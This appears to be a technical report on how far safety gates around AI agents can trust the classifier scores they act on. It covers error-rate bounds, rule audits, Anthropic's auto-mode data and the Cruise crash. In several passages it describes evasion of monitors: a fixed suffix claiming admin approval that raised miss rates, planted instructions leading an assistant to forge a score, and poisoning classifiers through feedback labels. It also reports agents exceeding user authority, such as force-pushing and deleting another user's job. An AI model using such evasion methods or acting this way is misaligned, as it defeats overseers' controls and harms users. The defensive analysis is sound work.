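# Assuring the classifier scores that feed a rule-based safety policy

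## What a rule-based gate guarantees and what it takes on trust

A rule-based safety policy is a fixed list of conditions that an automated system's actions must meet, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending certain files outside a company. The program that applies the list is called a *gate*. It checks each proposed action before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person to decide. Software engineers now put gates around AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to send email, move money, edit files or run commands. The check has to come first because some of these actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

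A gate can compute or look up some of the facts its rules need. Others, such as whether a letter reveals somebody's medical history, require a judgement about meaning. That judgement usually comes from a *classifier*, a learned model that turns content into a label or a score. (A language model that rates emails for risk counts as one.) If the classifier gives a harmful email a low score, the email can go out even though the rule is right and the code that applies it has no bugs. Assuring the scores means finding out how often they are wrong, whether somebody can make them wrong on purpose, and what the gate can still guarantee in either case.

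### An assistant with three rules

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced*, a theory of run-time checks on agents, describes an assistant that acts for a user through two tools. One sends an email, given a recipient and a body. The other transfers money, given a recipient and an amount. The assistant works under three rules:

- The *data rule*: never email a body that contains personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
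- The *cap rule*: never let the day's transfers to any one recipient add up to more than a fixed cap.
- The *revocation rule*: after the user revokes access, send nothing further.

To enforce the cap rule, the gate keeps a running total per recipient per day. Suppose the cap is $500 and a recipient's total is $420. A transfer of $100 would bring the total to $520, so the gate blocks it and leaves the total at $420. A transfer of $80 would still go through. The date is the only thing the gate cannot work out alone, so Ray has a trusted clock supply it. If the assistant could supply the date, it could start a new day whenever it had used up the cap. The revocation rule needs only one stored bit, which flips when the user withdraws access. Amounts, totals, dates and revocations are *checkable inputs*, facts that a gate can establish by computation or from a record.

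The gate can also check half of the data rule directly, by looking up the recipient on the list. The other half, whether the text identifies a person, is a *judged input*. A pattern search will find phone numbers and account numbers, but no pattern covers "the tenant upstairs who started chemotherapy in March". Only a human or a trained model can estimate whether text like that identifies someone, and either can be wrong.

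A classifier that does the reading returns a score *s*, here between 0 and 1, with higher scores for riskier text. The *threshold* θ is the score at which the rule switches from allowing to blocking. Wherever θ lies, two errors are possible, and each has its own rate:

miss rate: β(θ) = Pr[*s* < θ | the email breaks the rule]

false-block rate: α(θ) = Pr[*s* ≥ θ | the email complies]

The miss rate is the share of emails containing personal data that the gate lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless emails that it blocks. Take 1,000 emails to unapproved recipients (for approved ones the score makes no difference), of which 50 contain personal data. With a miss rate of 2% and a false-block rate of 10%, the gate lets through one leak on average and holds up 95 harmless messages. A higher threshold would release some of the 95 but let through more leaks. Both rates also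 depend on the population of emails, so the same classifier at the same threshold will have different rates on a different population, which is why measuring them takes some care.

### From the reference monitor to Ray's theorem

The idea of a small, separate checker is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The operating systems of the day had more than 100,000 instructions, much of that code had unrestricted access to memory, and Anderson thought it practically impossible to validate them. Anderson proposed a *reference monitor* that would check every attempt by a program to reach data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. Only the monitor would then have to be correct. Anderson set three requirements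 for it: nobody can tamper with it, the system invokes it every time, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test, exhaustively if necessary. A modern classifier is far too large to meet the last requirement, which is a good reason to keep it out of the gate and use it only to supply an input.

Anderson also noted in 1972 that once such a mechanism is in place, the concern becomes the authorizations, the list of who may do what. Even a correct checker can make wrong decisions if that list is wrong.

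Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a checker that watches the steps of a running program, and stops it when the next step would break the policy, can enforce only *safety properties*. These are policies that forbid some definite bad event, so every violation shows up after finitely many steps. Schneider's standard example is "no send after file read". An automaton with two states enforces it. It starts in the state "no file read" and moves at the first read to "file read", where it has no transition for a send. The revocation rule has the same form. "A customer who pays will eventually get the service" is not a safety property, because after any finite number of steps the seller could still deliver. A ban on information flow is not one either, because whether one value reveals another depends on what would have happened in other runs, and a monitor observes only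 the current run.

Schneider noted that the mechanism's input must correspond to what the program really does, and that making it "both correct and complete" is a separate job of instrumentation. The terms in the rule must also cover what people mean by them. The automaton prevents sending after reading only if every way of sending a message counts as a send, and Schneider warned that some ways may be buried deep in the system. In the email assistant, one such way would be a calendar invitation with a free-text field. Basin and co-authors (2012) later refined the setting by separating the actions a monitor can stop from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

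Ray carries the result over to agents, whose actions are often irreversible and carry unbounded data such as names and amounts. Ray's gate decides before the action commits. It enforces a policy exactly if it is both sound and transparent. It is *sound* if the actions that take effect never break the policy, whatever the assistant proposes. It is *transparent* if it changes nothing when everything the assistant proposes complies. The theorem is that a deterministic gate can do this exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory, and the right tests, to recognise which finite histories are still good. This holds relative to a fixed set of yes-or-no facts that the gate can query and that the theorem assumes to be true.

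In symbols, let *A** be the set of finite sequences of actions. For a policy *P*, Bad(*P*) contains the shortest sequences that break *P* beyond repair, and Good(*P*) contains the finite sequences that do not begin with any of those. Π = (π₁, …, πₘ) is the list of available facts, each 0 or 1. *T* stands for the tests that rules may use, such as equality of names or comparing a running total with a constant. RA[*T*; Π] is the class of policies whose good histories an automaton can recognise with those tests, those facts, a bounded number of storage registers and a counter for each recipient. Then, for any policy that some behaviour satisfies,

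*P* is exactly enforceable by a gate with means (*T*; Π) ⇔ *P* is a safety property and Good(*P*) ∈ RA[*T*; Π].

The right-to-left direction holds because a gate can run the automaton alongside the assistant and block any action that would take the automaton into a bad state. A blocked action has no outside effect, so the automaton stays in the same state. The gate therefore lets no violation take effect and never blocks a compliant assistant.

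For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces *P* exactly but *P* is not a safety property. Then some endless sequence of actions breaks *P*, yet every finite prefix of it could still have continued into a compliant sequence. Transparency requires the gate to allow each prefix, so the whole forbidden sequence takes effect and the gate is not sound, which is a contradiction. Ray gives the example "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". A gate cannot enforce this policy, because it cannot take back a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment would interfere with a customer who was about to confirm. A monitor that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives can enforce it.

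For a judged input, the guarantee depends on Π. Ray calls the theorem's setting the oracle case and defines it by α = β = 0, meaning no false alarms and no misses. The cap and revocation rules come close to this case if the ledger and clock are sound. The data rule would need a bit for "this body contains personal data", which no program computes. A program can compute "this body scores 0.5 or more". If that bit is used instead, the construction works as before, line by line, but for a different policy: *never email a body that scores 0.5 or more to an unapproved recipient*. The gate enforces this policy without exception, but how far it also enforces the data rule depends entirely on how often the two bits agree. Ray acknowledges this and uses "certified" only for enforcement relative to fixed facts or to a statistical bound under stated assumptions.

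*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) provides some experimental support for treating the facts and the rule engine as separate problems. The system gathers facts about third-party tools from descriptions, system-call traces, trial runs and source code, then passes the same facts to one of three engines: a logic program, a set of hand-written scores and checks, or a language model that reads the facts and the policy. All three engines classified all 20 run-time scenarios correctly. Removing the rules about dangerous combinations of tools substantially reduced performance, so the content of the rules still mattered. Twenty scenarios are too few to rank engines that all score full marks, but the test gives no reason to expect a more rigorous engine to make up for poor facts. The paper's threat model assumes that policy evaluation runs correctly.

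### How much a false view can cost

If the facts can be false, we want a limit on the damage they can do. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, derive one for systems in which a learned model decides on requests for access and a small gate overrides it on a list of requests that nobody may grant. Their argument assumes only that the gate's code is correct and runs on every request. It assumes nothing about the learned model, so the limit holds even if an attacker controls the model completely.

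The gate does not receive the request as it is in the world. It receives a *view* of it: some attributes, some records, perhaps a score. Consider only requests that the rules require the gate to deny, and let ε be the share of these whose view hides the fact:

ε = Pr[the view shows no reason to deny | the gate must deny]

The requests that the gate must deny now fall into two groups. In a share 1 − ε of them the view is right on this point, so the gate denies, and the chance of a grant is 0. In the remaining share ε the gate finds no reason to step in and passes on whatever the learned model decided. Call the chance that the model grants such a request *p*. Adding up the two groups gives

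Pr[grant | must deny] = (1 − ε) · 0 + ε · *p* = ε*p* ≤ ε.

For the data rule, with a sound approved list, ε is the classifier's miss rate. Suppose it is 2%, and over some months the assistant receives 500 requests, from people or in documents, to send personal data to somebody unapproved. The classifier will miss about 10 of these. If the assistant goes ahead with all 10, 10 emails leak and the leak rate is 2%, the most that the bound allows. If it declines nine of them, one email leaks and the rate is 0.2%. Estimating *p* from the assistant's general refusal rate would be a mistake, because the relevant cases are the ones the classifier missed, and a text subtle enough to get past the classifier may well get past the assistant too.

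The bound is reached when *p* = 1, meaning the learned model grants every request whose danger the view hides. An attacker who controls the assistant, for instance through instructions planted in a web page it reads, can bring this about. *p* is also 1 by construction when an engineer measures the miss rate on *proposed* emails, the ones the assistant has already decided to send, unless something else, such as the revocation rule or a human reviewer, can still block them. If the gate is the last check before the mail server, the miss rate on proposed emails is the leak rate.

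The 2% miss rate applies to each attempt. If every attempt is a violation and the misses are independent, Ray's formula gives the chance that at least one of *H* attempts succeeds as 1 − (1 − β)^*H*, where β is the miss rate. At β = 0.02, that chance first exceeds 50% at the 35th attempt. Someone who learns from each block may need fewer attempts.

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested the bound in simulation, using an access policy they wrote and corrupting the gate's information in several ways. When attributes were missing, ε was 0.598. The system then granted 2.8% of the requests that the gate should have denied when it used an ordinary learned model, and 59.8% when it used a model that approves every request. With an out-of-date policy, ε was 0.148 and the corresponding rates were 2.9% and 14.8%. In all 30 runs, the rate for the model that approves every request exactly equalled the bound.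 These figures depend on the corruptions chosen and are not estimates for any real system. The gap between the two models does carry over, so a trial with a well-behaved model can make a badly informed gate look safe.

In the simulation's control condition, the corruption only added spurious reasons to deny. The view was wrong about 13.5% of all requests, but the gate granted no forbidden ones. So a single figure for accuracy, or for disagreement between the view and the truth, does not bound the harm and can mislead in both directions. Reports on a gate should give the miss rate, which bounds leaks, separately from the false-block rate, which measures lost service.

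### What belongs to the trusted base

The *trusted base* is the set of components whose failure can break the guarantee. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati list these components for their architecture, and the list applies fairly directly to the email assistant.

| Component | In the email example | In the trusted base? | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | the assistant | no | nothing, on requests that the rules name |
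| Gate code | the program that applies the three rules | yes | unlimited grants |
| Deny rules | the wording of the three rules | yes | wrong denials |
| Store of attested attributes | approved list, transfer totals, date, revocation record | yes | ε rises above zero |
| Path to the actuator | the only route to the mail server and the bank | yes | actions bypass the gate |
| Statistical filter ahead of the gate | an extra risk screen on proposals | only for its own error rate | that error rate no longer holds; named requests stay blocked |
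| Audit log | the record of decisions | records only | emergency overrides go unnoticed |

With one exception, the learned parts of this architecture can fail without raising ε, at least on the named requests, because the gate runs after them and takes its facts from the attested store. The exception is the data rule's classifier. Its output is one of the facts on which the gate acts, so it belongs in the row of the attested store, where a failure raises ε. Once a rule depends on a score, the classifier is part of the trusted base, along with whatever carries the score to the gate.

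The classifier is the hardest component to trust because people can't check its few billion learned weights the way they can read the gate's code or compare the ledger with the bank's records.

### Harms that no rule names

Everything so far concerns requests that the gate must block under the rules. Requests that the rules allow can be just as harmful. The assistant might email the terms of an unannounced merger to a competitor without including any personal data. It might send $400, which is under the cap, to one swindler or to each of twenty.

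On these the gate contributes nothing, and Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati prove it in two lines. By definition the gate overrides a decision only if the view matches a deny rule. If the view is correct and no rule covers the request, there is no match, so the output of the gate equals its input, whatever that was. The rate of unsafe grants on the uncovered requests is therefore identical with the gate and without it. In their simulation it was 27.6% both ways, with no difference on any run. (A view with false alarms would block a few of these requests by accident, which is hardly a defence to rely on.)

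Writing more rules is sometimes the right remedy. But rules written by hand from a policy's prose often forbid things that the policy allows, as the same paper's audit showed. A new rule may also need a new judged input. For example, "Never email confidential business plans" would cover the merger but require a second classifier with its own miss rate.

### Cheaper proofs make stronger gates

The gate code has the worst failure in the table, unlimited grants, but its assurance also improved the most in 2026. Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program has a stated property. It used to take experts years and, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), was too expensive for almost everyone. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that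 the language model Claude, in a joint project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for testing open-source software, and that the proofs ran to 180 million lines.

A gate for three rules is far smaller than most software libraries, so there is now little excuse for leaving one unproved. The new methods can also help with the code around the gate. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati assume, without proving it, that nothing alters a request between the check and the action. In the email case, they assume that nobody swaps the body after the gate has approved it. The new methods can address timing faults of this general kind. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny,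 who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model formalize the company's toolkit for building agents and got 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions from a couple of short prompts.

A proof about the data rule would show that for every recipient, every body and every score *s*, if the recipient is not on the list and *s* ≥ θ, the code returns "block". Because the score is a variable, the theorem holds whether the score comes from a good classifier, a bad one or a random number generator. It is therefore a strong statement about the code but no evidence about the score. Tolmach and Klaus argue more generally that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification, so as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and what to assume. They write for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of work, but the point is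 logical and holds whoever makes it. Easier proofs would not solve the problem for the classifier, because nobody has a formal definition of "contains personal data" to prove anything against.

*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys a branch of computer science that proves guarantees for programs that act on fallible predictions. Researchers in this field study how well a program does when the prediction is perfect and how badly it can do when the prediction is arbitrary. Programs that stay safe in the bad case often do so by relying partly on a method that ignores the prediction. Zhao and colleagues caution that a language model may supply an input of the required type, but that no guarantee of this sort follows without a new model and a new proof. For the data rule, the method that ignores the prediction is to block every email to an unapproved recipient.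 This never leaks data, but it also stops all the harmless mail to those recipients, and letting any of that mail through requires relying on the score.

### Three parts of an honest input

To justify that reliance, the score must be an *honest input*, which has three qualities. An input can have one of these without having the next.

A score is *authentic* if it comes unaltered from the source it names. Suppose the classifier writes its score into a file that the assistant can edit, and the assistant, following a planted instruction, changes 0.9 to 0.1. The gate then applies its rule to the forged score. Ordinary security engineering, such as digital signatures and separate storage, deals with this.

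An input is *accurate* if it is true at a stated rate. An authentic input can still be false. The approved list may carry a valid signature and still include a contractor who left in the spring. In the simulation with an out-of-date policy, 14.8% of the requests that the gate had to deny looked acceptable for this kind of reason. A signature on the score of 0.1 for the sentence about the tenant upstairs proves which classifier produced the score, but the score is wrong because the sentence identifies a patient.

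It is *resistant* if it stays accurate when someone would gain from it being false. Accuracy on ordinary emails is weak evidence of resistance, because the people who wrote those emails were not trying to get past a classifier. Ray added one fixed suffix, 16 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), to each of 35 violating instructions in a benchmark. The suffix suggested that an administrator had already given approval, but the violation itself stayed the same. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 classifiers. Ray chose the suffix in advance and did not search for a better one, so an attacker could do at least this well against those classifiers.

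The running total behind the cap rule has all three qualities if the ledger and the clock are sound. The gate computes the total itself from the transfers it has allowed, the sum is exact, and the wording of a payment request cannot change it.

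## Finding the ways an input can be false

An engineer can vouch for the running total because every number in it has a known origin. The other inputs need the same scrutiny before anyone measures an error rate, because a test usually covers only the failures someone has already thought of.

The place to start is the wording of the rules. List every term whose truth can change a decision, including terms such as "recipient" that hardly look like inputs. Then, for each one, establish who or what produces the value, who can influence what the producer receives, which direction of error would let a violation through, and how anybody would find out that the value had been false. For the email assistant, the result might look like this:

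| Input | Producer | Who can influence what the producer receives | Dangerous error | How it would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | the user or an administrator | anyone who can ask for an entry | an entry that should have gone | a regular check against current contacts |
| Match between an address and the list | the gate's lookup | whoever chooses the address | a stranger matches an approved entry | a puzzled reply, if any |
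| Personal-data score | the classifier | authors of any text that reaches the email, including the assistant | score too low | someone rereads a sample of sent mail, or the victim complains |
| Transfer amount | the payment request | the assistant, or whoever wrote the invoice | the gate reads a lower amount than the bank does | the bank statement |
| Running total | the gate's ledger | a payee with several accounts | total too low | comparison with the bank's records, grouped by owner |
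| Date | the trusted clock | whoever can set the clock | the date runs ahead and resets the total early | a second clock |
| Revocation bit | the user, through a settings page | whoever can delay or drop the message | access still looks valid | the user notices new activity |
| A reviewer's approval | a person | the assistant, which words the request | approval given too readily | a later audit |

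The running total can be wrong even when the addition is correct. The cap applies to each recipient, and the gate identifies recipients by name or account number, so a swindler with four accounts gets four caps. The total therefore depends on a judgement about whether different accounts belong to the same person.

Missing values also belong on the list. In the simulation by Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, missing attributes raised ε more than any other corruption, because an empty field did not trigger a denial. For each input, somebody has to decide what the gate does when the value is missing.

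The last column is easy to neglect. A sender whose email is wrongly blocked notices and complains, but when the gate misses a leak, the email is delivered as usual and the person whose diagnosis it contained may never find out. A log of complaints therefore records false blocks and almost no misses, and a team that sets the threshold by complaints will keep raising it.

### Errors that nobody intends

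Some harmless emails look risky and some leaks look harmless, so their scores overlap and no threshold separates them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a gate in everyday use, a language model that approves or blocks a coding agent's riskier commands in place of the user. A quick first pass, told to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 from Anthropic's own staff. It missed 6.6% of 52 commands in which the agent had exceeded what the user authorised. Anthropic then sent the flagged actions to a second pass, which had the same input but was told to reason carefully. This cut the false-block rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, much as raising a threshold would. With only 52 dangerous commands, 17% means about nine misses, so the true rate could be well above or below it.

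In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger correctly but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to shared code), which doesn't mention force-pushing, a command that overwrites the shared history. A data rule with an exception for consent would have the same weakness, because "Send Dana the file" may or may not cover the medical annex at the back.

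A score can also be badly wrong far from the threshold. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, explain why this happens in robot vision. Developers usually split one collection of images into training and test sets, so both contain the same kinds of scene. The test result therefore predicts little about other kinds of scene, on which a network often gives wrong answers with high confidence. Language classifiers have the same problem. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the model that did best on published test prompts classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones, although the new prompts may also have been harder. If a firm trains its classifier on business letters and then starts handling chat messages, a leak in a chat may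 score 0.02, which is too low for any usable threshold to catch.

Sometimes the text doesn't contain the answer at all. "The tenant in 4B is behind with the rent again" identifies nobody to a stranger, but it identifies one person to a reader who knows the building. A classifier that receives only the body of the email must give both cases the same score. Suppose a share *q* of the emails with that body break the rule. Allowing them all is wrong for a share *q*, and blocking them all is wrong for 1 − *q*, so any fixed verdict has

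error on these emails ≥ min(*q*, 1 − *q*)

however good the classifier is. Better training can't lower this floor, but more input can. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a repair of this kind. Uploading code to a shared repository is routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public, so the gate now checks which it is before the command runs. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it also supplies the classifier with the current state of the files.

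Engineers sometimes withhold context from a classifier on purpose. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and tool results from the classifier's input, because an agent can argue persuasively for a bad command and a web page can contain planted instructions. As a result, if a command contains "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent looked up from one it invented. Anthropic accepted this limitation, partly because including the extra text had made the classifier worse at catching commands that went too far.

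### Errors that somebody wants

The classifier's input often comes from the person who would gain from a low score. A learned model associates features of a text, such as its tone or stated purpose, with a label. An author who can change those features but leave the violation in place can make the score wrong. The classifier is still applying what it learned, but to a text that the author designed to fall outside the learned pattern, so its developer couldn't detect a fault by examining the classifier alone.

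Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, tried this on auto mode for two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had seen. The 7% rate applies to attacks built to find weaknesses and is weak evidence of the miss rate on ordinary traffic.

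An attacker can also tamper with the classifier before anyone installs it, by adding false examples to the training data or changing the labels on real ones so that the model learns to pass a chosen kind of text. With an email classifier, the attacker might do this through a button marked "this block was a mistake", if the developer retrains on those reports, or through a contractor who labels examples. A test set drawn from the same collection would carry the same false labels, so the tampered classifier could pass its test. This report includes the failure because of its mechanism, as well-documented cases in deployed gates are hard to find.

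The gate that Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati studied protects against a poisoned model only if the gate's facts come from a source other than that model. The data rule's classifier supplies one of those facts, so an inventory should record who can alter the classifier's training examples as well as who can alter the text it scores.

### Errors on the way to the gate

A gate can apply an accurate score to the wrong text. Suppose the classifier gives the third draft of an email 0.1, the assistant then adds a paragraph about a patient, and the gate looks up the score by the subject line. The gate finds the old score, which is authentic and was accurate for the third draft, but was not computed from the new text. A certificate that ties the score to one exact version of the text can prevent this error.

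Anthropic recorded a similar mismatch in its incident log. A user told an agent "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The instruction was genuine, but the job might have belonged to someone else. Matching by name or position works nearly all the time, so the exceptions are hard to spot in testing.

Extraction causes a subtler problem by dropping the source of a claim. In many systems, a language model reads documents and fills in a form, and ordinary code then applies rules to the form. If an invoice says "our company is a verified supplier", the model may enter "verified supplier: yes". A lookup in the official register of suppliers would have produced the same entry, so the gate has no way to distinguish a checked fact from the supplier's claim about itself.

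*If an LLM Extracts the Inputs, Is Your Deterministic Score Really Deterministic?* (hexisteme, 2026) describes how unverified inputs got past a safeguard. The developer's program rated candidates, such as software libraries, from 0 to 100 and recommended adopting or avoiding them. A language model collected the evidence, and each item carried a tag for how reliable it was. The program required a minimum number of items tagged as fact, but its scoring formula used the values of all items, including unverified ones. One candidate with a single verified fact and nine unverified claims from the web scored 94, and the program recommended adopting it. The developer then changed the formula so that unverified values could lower a score but never raise it, and the program recommended avoiding the same candidate.

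This is one person's account of their own system, but the flaw is easy to reproduce on paper, and hexisteme acknowledges that the repair leaves gaps. The new code accepts a value as fact only if it came from an approved web address. This establishes which site the model visited, but the model can still misreport what the page said or leave out a line that contradicts the reported value. Fetching the page again independently and comparing the values would catch some of these errors.

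*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general remedy for vehicles and robots. Along with each label, a learned component should pass on the evidence behind it, the time and place for which it holds, an estimate of uncertainty and the conditions under which the prediction is reliable. It should also be able to return "unknown". The paper is a research agenda without experiments, but the email gate could easily adopt the "unknown" output. A classifier that must always return a number between 0 and 1 can't signal that the attachment was in a language it can't process.

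### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

A road accident in San Francisco shows how much harm a false input can do when the rule runs as designed. Cruise operated driverless taxis in the city, and after a collision they would either pull over or stop in place. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on facts such as who else was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed.

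That evening, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultants Exponent. Exponent found that the car began to brake a quarter of a second before contact and struck the woman with its front bumper at 18.6 mph. The collision detection system worked out where the impact had occurred from the tracked positions of objects just before contact. By then the car's lidar sensors, which locate objects with laser light, could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the adjacent lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

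The car would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for a side impact it was supposed to pull over. It stopped 1.78 seconds after contact, started moving again 0.05 seconds later and dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.

The map also mislabeled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, where it was allowed to stop, but because of the wrong label the system did not accept the position. Exponent called the false side impact the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor, and found no hardware failure or software fault. The system had also repeatedly lost its classification of the woman as a pedestrian, but this made no difference, because after a collision it treated everything except vehicles as it would a pedestrian.

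Better evidence was available from a side camera, which had the woman's lower legs in view the whole time. The system detected them briefly but did not classify or track them. The drag ended because her body resisted the car's motion until the car detected that one rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others. This put the car into a fault mode 5.8 seconds after contact, and it came to rest three seconds later. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argued that the car had enough recent evidence of having struck a person that it should have needed a remote operator's permission to move at all.

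Cruise took hours to grasp what had happened. Shortly after midnight, staff who didn't know about the dragging drafted a statement that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. The company at large wasn't told that the car had moved on with the woman underneath until 3:45 a.m., when a director sent a message. Cruise then spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to find out when the same thing could happen again. It recalled the software on 950 units and issued an update that, according to Cruise, would have kept the car stationary.

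Neither the recall notice nor the public part of the investigation identifies the component that misclassified the impact as a learned model. Exponent describes only the model that predicts other road users' movements as deep learning. It says collision detection compared several streams of data with a dynamic threshold, but most of the details are redacted. The accident is therefore evidence about rules that act on false inputs, whatever produces them, and can't be used to estimate how often learned classifiers err.

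### Approvals and rules that people supply

When a gate sends an action to a person, the person's answer is a judged input with its own miss rate. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers to use its coding agent. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while the auto-mode classifier blocked 89%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own at stake and Anthropic had a product to promote, so the gap may be narrower elsewhere, but the results are still a poor basis for assuming that a person's answer is correct.

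People also write the deny rules, and no proof about the gate's code can reveal a mistake in them. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati audited such rules for five public access policies. Each policy exists as a prose description and as a set of formal rules that grant access. Someone who had only the prose wrote the deny clauses, and a program then compared each clause with every request that the formal rules grant. A clause is *unsound* if it blocks any of those requests.

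The audit separated clauses that transcribed a restriction in the prose, such as "only X may do Y", from those that added a restriction the sentence did not contain. Even the faithful transcriptions were often unsound. One of the paper's authors wrote 23 of them, and 16 were unsound, a rate of 0.70. Three language models, working separately, had rates of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66. The human evidence comes from one person, who had also seen the results, and only two of the five policies contained such restrictions. But for 15 sentences, every writer who attempted them wrote an unsound clause, which suggests that the prose is the source of the problem.

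The word "only" causes these wrongly blocked requests. One policy states, "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices." Read on its own, this forbids everyone else. But another rule lets auditors read invoices, and the policy grants whatever *any* of its rules grants. The writer had one subsection in mind, while a deny clause based on the sentence applies everywhere. The researchers traced 137,454 wrongly blocked requests and found that a rule other than the one behind the clause had granted 97% of them.

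Adding the organisation's name to a clause sometimes helps. In a policy shared by several companies, one company's restriction on who may receive stock notices blocked 20 legitimate requests at another, and naming the company fixed this. This repair worked for only 11 of 79 unsound clauses. Other organisations' rules alone accounted for 62% of the wrongly blocked requests, but the word "only" in a sentence usually applies to just one subsection of an organisation's rules, so most clauses, like the one about invoices, still clashed with something else in the same organisation's rules.

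The program checked every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy, and took about a tenth of a second for 55 clauses on a 2014 laptop. Testing a sample would have been much weaker. If a clause wrongly blocks 400 requests out of 600,000, the chance that 1,000 random requests include none of them is

(1 − 400/600,000)^1000 ≈ 0.51,

so the test would miss the fault about half the time.

Without the check, the four sets of clauses would have blocked between 16% and 78% of the requests that the policies grant. The clauses that passed the check blocked none of these, but they also covered fewer of the requests that the policies forbid, at most 3% for one policy and between 15% and 50% for the other. Unsound clauses can look cautious because they also reduce wrongful grants. On one policy, the author's unchecked set cut the rate of wrongly granted requests from 0.30 to 0.08, so anyone who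 looked only at that rate would have preferred it, but it also withheld 54% of the legitimate requests.

The opposite fault, a clause that covers no request, is harder to notice. Of the 113 clauses that the language models wrote, 12 had this fault. One policy restricts "registered private receivers", but all 16 private receivers in its records are unregistered, so a clause that states the restriction faithfully blocks nothing. A clause that covers no request passes the soundness check automatically. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati therefore also require each clause to cover at least one request, which the same run of the program can check.

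A check this thorough needs a complete list of requests and a definite answer for each, which access policies have. For the data rule, nobody can list every email that the assistant might write and look up whether it contains personal data, so the misses have to be estimated from a sample that people have labelled.

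## Measuring how often the classifier misses

A miss rate is a share of some population, so whoever measures it has to decide which emails the sample should represent before labeling any. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a learned component's error rate by weighting each possible input by the probability that it occurs in use. Software engineers call this set of probabilities the *operational profile*. For the data rule's miss rate, the inputs are the violating emails that reach the gate, each weighted by how often it occurs there.

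Ray tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier released by Meta, on a set of 60 hand-labelled tool calls and on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of tasks for agents. The classifier missed 15% of the violations in the first and 46% in the second. It blocked 9% and 10% of the harmless items, respectively. A published miss rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate at a particular gate.

The sample should come from the gate's own traffic, and people must label emails the classifier passed as well as emails it flagged. A team that collects violations only from blocked messages will measure a miss rate of zero, because the classifier caught all of them.

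### The trade-off curve

Once the emails have labels, moving θ from one end of the scale to the other gives a series of pairs, each a miss rate with its false-block rate. Plotted together, they form the classifier's trade-off curve, which statisticians call the ROC curve. Ray's synthetic classifier makes a convenient example because its curve follows from a formula. Compliant actions get scores from a normal distribution with mean 0, violating ones from a normal distribution with mean 2.5, and both have a standard deviation of 1 (so these scores are not confined to the range from 0 to 1). The pairs work out as follows:

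| Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 72% |

This classifier is good by most standards, but cutting its miss rate from 10% to 1% quadruples the amount of harmless mail it blocks, because the last few violations look like ordinary messages.

Ray writes roc(β) for the lowest false-block rate that any rule, including a randomised one, can reach at miss rate β with given information. No rule that uses only the classifier's score can beat the curve for that score. Neyman and Pearson showed that the best rule blocks an action when its score is sufficiently more likely to come from a violation than from a compliant action. If this likelihood ratio rises with the score, a simple threshold is already optimal, and a team that dislikes every point on the curve needs a better classifier or more information.

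### Ranking and the threshold

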